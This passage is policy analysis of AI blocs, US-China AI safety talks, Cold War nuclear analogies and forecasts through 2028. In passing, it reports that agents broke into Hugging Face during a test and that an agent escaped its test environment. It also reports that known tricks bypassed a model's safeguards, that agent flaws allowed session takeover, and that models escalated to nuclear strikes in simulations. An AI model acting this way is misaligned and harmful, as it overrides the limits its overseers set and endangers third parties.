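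Sabotage could also make the race more dangerous without stopping it. If an attack cut the lead in the worked example from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The leader would probably also become more hostile. If the attack put the leader behind, it would be the one with a reason to gamble.

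## Do blocs help or hinder agreement on AI safety?

Rivals can also agree to limit a race. The United States and the Soviet Union led blocs that were ready to destroy each other, yet together they built most of the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Superpowers that colluded

Scholars used to explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 either as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced unfair terms on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two explanations in a game-theoretic model.

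In the model, most states comply willingly because they would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers, but a few want nuclear weapons regardless and have to be stopped. A superpower that does this alone bears the whole burden and may also lose out to its rival. If Washington pressed a friendly state to stop, Moscow could offer that state help and gain a new client. Each superpower therefore enforces the rules only if the other does too, and enforcement is feasible only because there are few states to police.

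Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers agreed privately and at the expense of certain states. In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop.

In the 1950s the superpowers still competed by sharing nuclear technology with their allies, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarizes work by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller. Soon afterwards they created the International Atomic Energy Agency together to put safeguards on that help. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China got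 the bomb and became much harder to manage.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews. He thinks the superpowers reached agreement because the Soviet Union had caught up and could now strike American cities. Moscow worried mainly about a West German bomb and less about France and China. He also points out that both superpowers relaxed the rules when they had more urgent priorities. Moscow did not criticize India's 1974 test, partly because India was useful against China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's program.

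Coe and Vaynman's data on how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join or broke the rules support their claim that collusion was common. Nuti's account of why it began seems more convincing, because Soviet fears about Germany were older and stronger than Soviet fears about China. If he is right, a leading bloc has less reason to negotiate while it is far ahead. Some Chinese observers believe Washington acts this way on AI, seeking guardrails when its lead is small and relying on pressure when its lead is large, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter essay from May 2026.

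### Coded locks for Moscow but not for Beijing

A state may also want its rival's weapons to be safer. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States acted on that wish. He compared four countries whose nuclear arsenals worried Washington. The United States shared safety technology with two of them and withheld it from the other two.

The best-known technology is the permissive action link, the coded lock that President Kennedy ordered for American weapons in Europe. In December 1962 a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it. In the 1990s, American weapons scientists went much further and worked directly with their Russian counterparts on warhead safety and security.

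China's scientists asked about the locks on US nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and the US declined to help. After September 2001, the US spent up to $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not provide the locks. American lawyers worried that providing them would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistani officers feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

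Ding argues that motive alone isn't enough, because the kind of technology also matters. Moscow could use the basic idea of a coded lock without any American engineer seeing a Soviet warhead. More complex systems have to fit a particular weapon, so both sides must reveal something about their designs and pass on tacit know-how. Scientists do that only if they already trust each other, as those at American and Russian laboratories did by the mid-1990s. American exchanges with Chinese laboratories were newer and ended after accusations of Chinese spying.

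Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of trust between governments. Russia in the 1990s was poor, friendly and dependent on American money, which would explain much of the cooperation. Still, the distinction between sharing an idea and working on a fitted system is useful for AI. Telling Beijing how an American laboratory responds when an agent escapes its test environment is sharing an idea, like the 1962 speech, while helping a Chinese company align a particular model is more like working on Russian warheads.

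### Joint testing inside the bloc

In April 2024 Britain and the US agreed that their new AI safety institutes would develop tests together and exchange staff. That November the institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release for biological, cyber and software skills. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. The institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December.

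Britain renamed its AI safety body the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two kept working together. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer session it was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills.

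The two governments share testing methods, staff time and findings, and they give developers a chance to fix problems before the public or an attacker finds them. But their access to models depends on developers and, increasingly, on the White House. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access, Britain had no enforceable right to it.

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US. Kenya and Singapore have no mutual-defense treaty with the US, but the other members largely match the American bloc. In a trial run, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method and in how each institute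 hosted the model could change the results. In late 2025 the members renamed the network to emphasize measurement and evaluation.

That trial is a good reason to start among friendly countries. If three cooperative institutes get different scores for the same model, Washington and Beijing could hardly rely on a limit based on such a score. The network is producing some of the methods that a wider agreement would need.

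The United States did not invite China to the San Francisco meeting. American officials had been disappointed by talks in Geneva that May because the Chinese delegation consisted mostly of diplomats and general policy officials, according to Geopolitechs. China set up its own counterpart to the institutes in February 2025. Excluding China probably made the network faster and more candid, but it also kept technical specialists in the two countries from getting to know each other, and such contacts mattered later in Ding's cases.

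### NATO's principles and the Pentagon's strategy

NATO adopted six non-binding principles for military AI in October 2021. Under them, allies should use AI lawfully, keep a human responsible for it, be able to explain and trace what it does, test that it is reliable, limit bias, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had adopted a similar list the year before, so the alliance was largely adopting an American position.

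The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to put the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release, and it requires AI contracts to allow any lawful use. In National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, President Trump called for faster military adoption of frontier AI and for protecting models from Chinese influence. According to ICDS, Europeans care less about speed for its own sake than about whether AI is safe, transparent and accountable.

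Both sides accept that military AI must be lawful. They differ over the other principles, especially reliability, because 30 days leaves little time to test how a general-purpose model behaves in combat. A European army that shares a command system with American forces could end up relying on a model that would fail the army's own tests.

The disagreement also weakens the bloc's position in talks with countries outside it. Until 2025 the US was the main advocate of rules for military AI. Its allies can still apply NATO's principles to their own forces, but they can hardly persuade China to accept limits that the US no longer emphasizes.

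### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it achieved little. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In November 2024, however, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

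Official talks then lapsed for more than a year. Geopolitechs gives much of the credit for reviving them to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed both governments. American restrictions that kept such a model from criminals and terrorists would be pointless if China released an equivalent, and vice versa. That resembles the problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, where neither superpower gains from enforcing a rule that the other undermines.

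At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments published nearly identical texts, neither of which defined an incident; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

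The channel would be most useful after an accident. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack. A call from Washington explaining what had happened, with technical details they could check, might prevent retaliation. But the call would help only if Chinese officials answered it, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

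Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 column *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

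Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 commitment because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. It is also weaker because, as Voice of America reported in November, it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer is "involved" whether they spend ten seconds approving each target on a computer's list or an hour checking the evidence. The promise is so vague that neither government would have to change anything it does now to keep it.

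The subject deserves a firmer promise. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A later study of twelve newer models found similar behavior, though simulations may not show how models would act in a real war.

### Who signs the declarations

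Larger groups of states have produced several non-binding texts on AI safety and military AI. The entries below come from government announcements and press reports. The Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military.

| Text | Date | Supporters | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
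| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations | No | Yes |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | No | No |
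| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | 6 countries, 10 companies | No | No |

In 2023 the United States and China were both willing to sign broad texts. But China did not join the American declaration on military AI or the Seoul blueprint, which included human control over nuclear weapons. Two months after Seoul, Xi agreed with Biden on much the same principle about nuclear weapons. Beijing therefore probably objected more to the American-led setting than to the principle, which is some evidence that a country can be less willing to sign a text when a rival bloc wrote it.

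Blocs explain the later disagreements less well. The United States has refused to sign texts that many of its closest allies signed, and Britain joined it in refusing to sign the 2025 Paris statement. The main change was in American policy, since the Trump administration objects to international rules for AI in general.

The Paris Call, which President Macron launched on November 9, 2026, has the smallest group of supporters. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, backed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call's advantage over most of the other texts is that companies that build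 frontier models made the promises themselves. If OpenAI warned Anthropic of a new way to get past safeguards, the warning would help whether or not any government had signed.

### Fewer parties at the table

A bloc can make a deal easier by reducing the number of governments that have to negotiate it. In the 1960s Washington pressed West Germany and Moscow pressed its own allies, so the two could settle the crucial wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models how the superpowers then dealt with everyone else. States that gave up little by complying joined on the treaty's terms, while those that gave up more also needed a private deal. The superpowers excluded and punished the states that would have had to give up the most.

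Negotiators of an AI agreement would need this help less. The US and China have nearly all the frontier models and the compute behind them, so a deal to limit the most advanced training could begin with two governments and perhaps a dozen companies. Allies could matter more for enforcement. The Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms that supply the chip industry could refuse to sell to a state that broke the agreement, much as the superpowers in Verdier's account punished states outside their agreement.

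Open-weight models complicate agreement because once companies release the weights, no government can enforce limits on who has them. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and limiting who can use them. If it does, the US and China will have similar controls and a shared interest in keeping models that are good at hacking away from criminals.

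Beijing also has a reason to avoid a two-power deal. It presents itself as a voice for developing countries and prefers to work through the United Nations, and Geopolitechs reports that some analysts worry a "G2" would damage that position. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Those partners may expect a say in any agreement, as may any countries that join China's bloc later.

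### Do chip controls spoil the talks?

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese analysts doubt that Washington wants mutual safety while it restricts China's access to chips, and suspect that safety talks are another way to hold China back. They also doubt that American promises would last, since Congress or the next president could reverse them. That doubt is reasonable because Washington stopped, resumed and widened chip sales to China within a single year.

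Cold War history suggests that an embargo need not prevent agreement. While CoCom was in force, the superpowers agreed on a partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several limits on missiles. In December 1987, the year of the Toshiba scandal, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. In 1975 the Soviet Union joined Western states in a new group to coordinate nuclear exports, while it was still a target of CoCom's controls.

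Recent events fit that history. Trump and Xi reached their November understanding in the same week that the US began restricting chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies. The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, though they may have limited the depth of the talks.

There is even less evidence that controls have given Washington bargaining power over safety. No public agreement has traded chips for a safety commitment. Beijing already limits imports of the H200, so an offer to sell more of them would be worth little. China would value chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory much more, but selling them would give up the most effective part of the controls. Washington could credibly offer to delay a new restriction, which would give up less, and it could end the delay if Beijing broke its word.

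The wider rivalry probably hinders agreement more than the chip controls alone. Ten years ago the US and China jointly opened a center for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organization that works on nuclear threats, writes that strategic competition has since derailed official work there, although experts from both countries still met at the center in July. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes a similar decline in nuclear diplomacy between the US, China and Russia. The US and Chinese governments stopped working together officially on preventing nuclear theft, even though that is about as clear a common interest as rivals can have.

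### Safety help that also raises capability

Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the answers people prefer, began partly as safety research but also made chatbots good enough to sell. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) call such gains "capability externalities" in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They add that tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive national-security information, since a good test question can contain information useful to a weapons-maker.

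The risk varies with what the two sides share. Incident reports and rules for when to stop a training run reveal little about how to build a stronger model. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends starting with such subjects and avoiding technical cooperation. A list of attacks that get past safeguards is riskier to share, because the recipient could use them. Training methods that make long-running agents more reliable are probably the riskiest, because an agent's capability depends largely on its reliability.

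Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts worry joint evaluations could become a way to spy on Chinese companies. The companies would probably refuse any inspection that gave outsiders a model's weights, code or training data. Testing only a model's answers would reveal less to outsiders, but the results would be weaker evidence because a company could submit a different model from the one it uses.

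MacCarthy's proposal tries to avoid both problems. A neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorized auditors would certify any model that met them, wherever it came from. The US would require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to host only certified models. This would make certification commercially valuable to Chinese developers without a treaty. The rule would not stop people from downloading uncertified weights from a site in another country, and Beijing would have to accept that the standards body was neutral.

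Limits on training or military use would also need verification, which is harder for AI than it was for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. They measured the neutrons from the warheads, which identified the missile without revealing much about its design. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, but experts don't yet agree on what these methods prove.

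Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research and shared protocols among the more suitable subjects for rivals to work on together. A tool that confirmed how much compute a data center had used, without exposing the model trained there, would reveal few secrets to either side. Neither side would trust such a tool if the other had built it alone.

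## Will military AI blocs concentrate or spread advanced AI by the end of 2028?

Anyone should be able to observe five outcomes by December 31, 2028: whether Washington and Beijing find a way to check each other's promises, how many countries can build frontier AI, how soon everyone else can download a similar model, whether Washington cuts off its allies again, and whether it ever gives an ally the weights of a frontier model.

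| Outcome on or by December 31, 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Countries with a developer within six months of the frontier | One: 45%. Two: 48%. Three or more: 7% |
| Lag of the best open-weight models | Up to 6 months: 40%. 6 to 12 months: 30%. Over a year: 30% |
| A US order takes away a frontier model that a treaty ally's government is already using | 40% |
| A publicly known pact gives an ally's government usable weights of an American frontier model | 7% |
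| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI, with some means of checking | 5% |

These rough judgments are based on how often similar things happened in the past, adjusted for how AI differs. The first two outcomes compare publicly available models on Epoch AI's index, and the first outcome counts only developers that train their own models from scratch.

### What a lag means when research speeds up

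All five forecasts depend on how fast frontier AI improves. The best recent evidence on that is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

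Public estimates of how fast AI is improving are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate of Anthropic's progress as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

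If AI progress doubled in speed, a six-month lag would cover as much progress as a one-year lag did before. China could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability widened.

The lag in months also takes time to reflect a change in pace. Suppose an American leader doubled its pace in October 2025, while a Chinese follower three months behind kept its old one. After a year, the follower would be nine months of old-pace progress beyond the leader's October 2025 position. The leader would have passed that point after four and a half months, so the lag would have grown from three months to seven and a half.

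The measured lag has not grown that much. On October 23, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights by November 4. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot took 93 days to match a closed American model. Probably either Chinese developers have sped up too, or the other American companies have sped up less than Anthropic.

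By December 4, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. Newer American models had nearly quadrupled the gap in six weeks.

Public scores also leave out any models that American companies keep for their own use. Anthropic's internal models show progress accelerating, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. A follower three months behind the public frontier may be much further behind the private one.

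### Two views of the next two years

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the AI Futures Project's November 10 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's finding as their main reason for expecting much faster progress. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress had put even odds on a superhuman researcher before 2029.

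Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, suggests the figure is now about ten because the easy ideas run out faster.

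Her model implies that chip controls would matter more if AI agents did the research. Research output in the model is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and compute, so a country with as many researchers as the United States and a seventh of its compute would produce improvements at about 38 percent of the American rate. AI agents would run on the same scarce chips, so labor would fall to a seventh as well and the rate would drop to 14 percent. Automated research would therefore make an advantage in chips much more valuable and concentrate production further. This calculation leaves out copying, which has been China's main way of making up for scarce compute.

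Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think AI's effects will be limited by how quickly people and organizations change. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the tests useful.

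For most military purposes, the second view looks right. Armed forces take years to buy equipment and retrain people, so an extra year of progress inside an American company might barely change what American or allied units can do in 2028. Hacking is an exception, since an attacker with a better model can use it the same day.

A superhuman AI researcher seems about as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2028. This forecast is later than the AI Futures Project's because that project's extrapolations rely on well-specified tasks and on a report whose key evidence is secret. If one arrives, China has perhaps a 35 percent chance of being within six months of the frontier. That figure would be much lower without the judgment of Lifland and colleagues that China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. If none arrives, the chance is about 70 percent. Combining the two cases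 gives China a little over a 50 percent chance of being within six months of the frontier.

### Will a third country build frontier AI?

After the United States, eight more states built nuclear weapons between 1949 and 1988, or about one every five years. At that rate, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that another state would build them in any two-year period.

The chance is much lower for AI because a newcomer has to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing. No national program in Europe, Asia or the Gulf has come close, and none has enough compute. The 7 percent estimate for a third country allows for a breakthrough that makes compute matter less. Such a breakthrough could come sooner than the size of today's data centers suggests, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models on less compute than outsiders had assumed.

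Whether China already counts depends on the measure. In 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the American lead on January 1, 2027 to be about two months on each of three measures, well below the four to eight months in most comparisons. In mid-2026, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index, roughly the level of Anthropic's Fable. Its members thought a chip shortage was most likely to prevent this.

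### Will the open-weight lag stay short?

Open release resembles the export of encryption software in the 1990s, when outsiders could get the code almost as soon as somebody published it. Frontier models have only partly followed that pattern, because the best one is always closed. Epoch AI has estimated that open models lag the best closed ones by three to four months overall.

Two things could lengthen the lag by 2028. Beijing seems to be moving toward keeping China's most capable models closed, and Chinese companies produce nearly all the best open models. Frontier developers may also speed up more than their followers can. In April, Sentinel's forecasters expected an open model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos around December 15, 2026, but their 90 percent range ran from May 2026 to May 2028.

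The case for a short lag is that one company can keep it short by publishing its weights. If Moonshot stops doing so, another developer that wants customers abroad can still publish its own. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and this has held up well since 2023.

### Will Washington cut off its allies again?

The United States has rarely cut an ally off completely from a shared military technology, and it has never withdrawn GPS. The clearest cases are Britain's loss of atomic cooperation in 1946 and Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 program in 2019. Two cases in eighty years imply a chance of about 5 percent in any two-year period.

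That figure is too low for hosted AI, which Washington can cut off with a letter, without recovering any equipment. It sent such a letter in June 2026, within months of the first models that it considered too dangerous to sell freely. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied customers had no remedy under their contracts. A second order could also use identity checks to exempt American customers, whose losses helped end the first one. Washington might also take direct control of a developer. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of US government control over an American AI company or project before 2029 at 23 percent.

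The 40 percent estimate could still be too high, because Washington can quietly ask a developer to hold back a new model before allies get access, rather than cut off access they already have. There is about an 85 percent chance that some allied governments will wait at least 30 days longer than American organizations for a new frontier model, since this has already happened with Mythos 5.

### Will an ally get the weights?

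American practice gives little reason to expect Washington to share frontier model weights with its allies. It shared nuclear weapon designs with Britain in 1958, after Britain had built its own hydrogen bomb, and it has kept the F-35's source code from every partner. No ally has reached the equivalent stage in AI. The companies that own the weights would also have to agree to share them, and if the weights were stolen, the theft could not be undone.

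An ally is much more likely to receive a sealed copy, an encrypted model that it could run in its own data center but not duplicate. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a publicly announced arrangement like this for a frontier model.

A war or a very large cyberattack could change the 7 percent estimate for usable weights. Britain gave the United States its best radar device in 1940 because it was losing and needed American factories. Similarly, if American developers ran short of electricity or safe sites, an ally with both could ask for more than hosted access.

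### Will the US and China agree on something they can check?

During the Cold War, the superpowers concluded about five major nuclear agreements with some way of checking compliance, from satellite photographs to inspectors. Over 46 years, that works out to about a one-in-five chance of such an agreement in any two-year period. But none came in the first 18 years, and the contest over frontier AI is only a few years old. There is also no accepted way to check what a rival is training.

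Metaculus forecasters gave a 9 percent chance that the US and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development, with or without verification. In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, forecasters gave a treaty that controls or monitors AI development a 16 percent chance by 2030 and a 25 percent chance by 2035. An agreement that both limits development and includes verification should be less likely than the first of these, so the estimate here is 5 percent.

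*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. Verification would be central because the parties do not trust each other. The current talks are far more modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against running them as an arms-control negotiation. It disagrees with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

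An AI accident that frightened rival governments could change this quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. However, each could detect the other's tests from outside, and a secret training run is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

### How likely is the middle reading?

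The earlier evidence is consistent with blocs spreading the use of advanced AI among allies, keeping its production concentrated and delaying rivals by months. There is about a 55 percent chance that this pattern will still hold at the end of 2028.

The claim about production is the most likely to be true, at 93 percent. On use, there is about an 85 percent chance that at least half of NATO's governments will rely on American frontier models in ordinary work, because many already have access and a cutoff would probably be short.

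The weakest claim is that rivals will trail by months. There is perhaps a 20 percent chance that China will be more than a year behind at the end of 2028, most likely because automated research has multiplied the American advantage in chips. There is a further 10 percent chance that China will have drawn level or gone ahead through theft, better methods or an American slowdown that Beijing did not join. Because progress may be faster by then, even a lag of eight or ten months might equal more than a year and a half of progress at the 2024 pace, so measuring the gap in months could understate the bloc's effect.

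### A tight, a loose or a broken bloc

A loose bloc, close to what exists now, is the most likely outcome, at about 60 percent. In this scenario, allies buy hosted access, usually after American customers, and Washington steps in when a model alarms officials. The Dutch and Japanese keep their own export controls and quarrel with Washington over new ones. China stays months behind. American companies keep racing each other, so nobody slows down for long, and talks with Beijing produce an incident channel and general statements.

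A tight bloc has about a 20 percent chance of forming, and it would probably take a shock, just as it took the Korean War to produce CoCom's longest control list. Washington would promise named allies access and install sealed models in their data centers. In return, the allies would stop their firms from servicing chipmaking machines in China. China's lag would grow slowly because machines already delivered wear out over years, so much of the effect would come after 2028. Meanwhile, Beijing would have more reason to take risks with safety. A deal with Beijing would be easier to enforce, since the bloc would control nearly every supplier, but Washington would feel less need for one.

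The remaining 20 percent is the probability that the bloc breaks apart. A second, longer cutoff or an imposed MATCH Act could lead European governments to move sensitive work to open-weight models and put less effort into chip controls. China would gain little by 2028, because new chipmaking machines take a year or more to install and bring into full production. More countries would try to train large models, but they would be too far behind to make the race at the frontier much more dangerous. Allies would also talk to Beijing separately, which might produce more agreements, but those agreements would not include the United States, which has most of the frontier developers.

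| Signs of | Tight bloc | Loose bloc | Broken bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Washington publishes criteria for allied access | Allies wait weeks for new models, with no published rule | European ministries drop American models for sensitive work |
| Lag | ASML stops servicing its better machines in China | China's lag stays between three and twelve months | Allies stop matching new American chip controls |
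| Racing | American developers pool compute or agree on a common pace | Single companies announce pauses of a few weeks | European governments pay for a frontier-scale training run |
| Safety talks | The US and its allies bring Beijing one joint proposal | Washington and Beijing meet regularly but publish no limits | Allies sign texts with China that Washington rejects |

The first of these signs may come from the MATCH Act. If Congress passes it and the Dutch adopt the controls within the 150 days, a tight bloc becomes more likely. If the Dutch refuse and Washington applies its own rules to ASML, a broken bloc becomes more likely.
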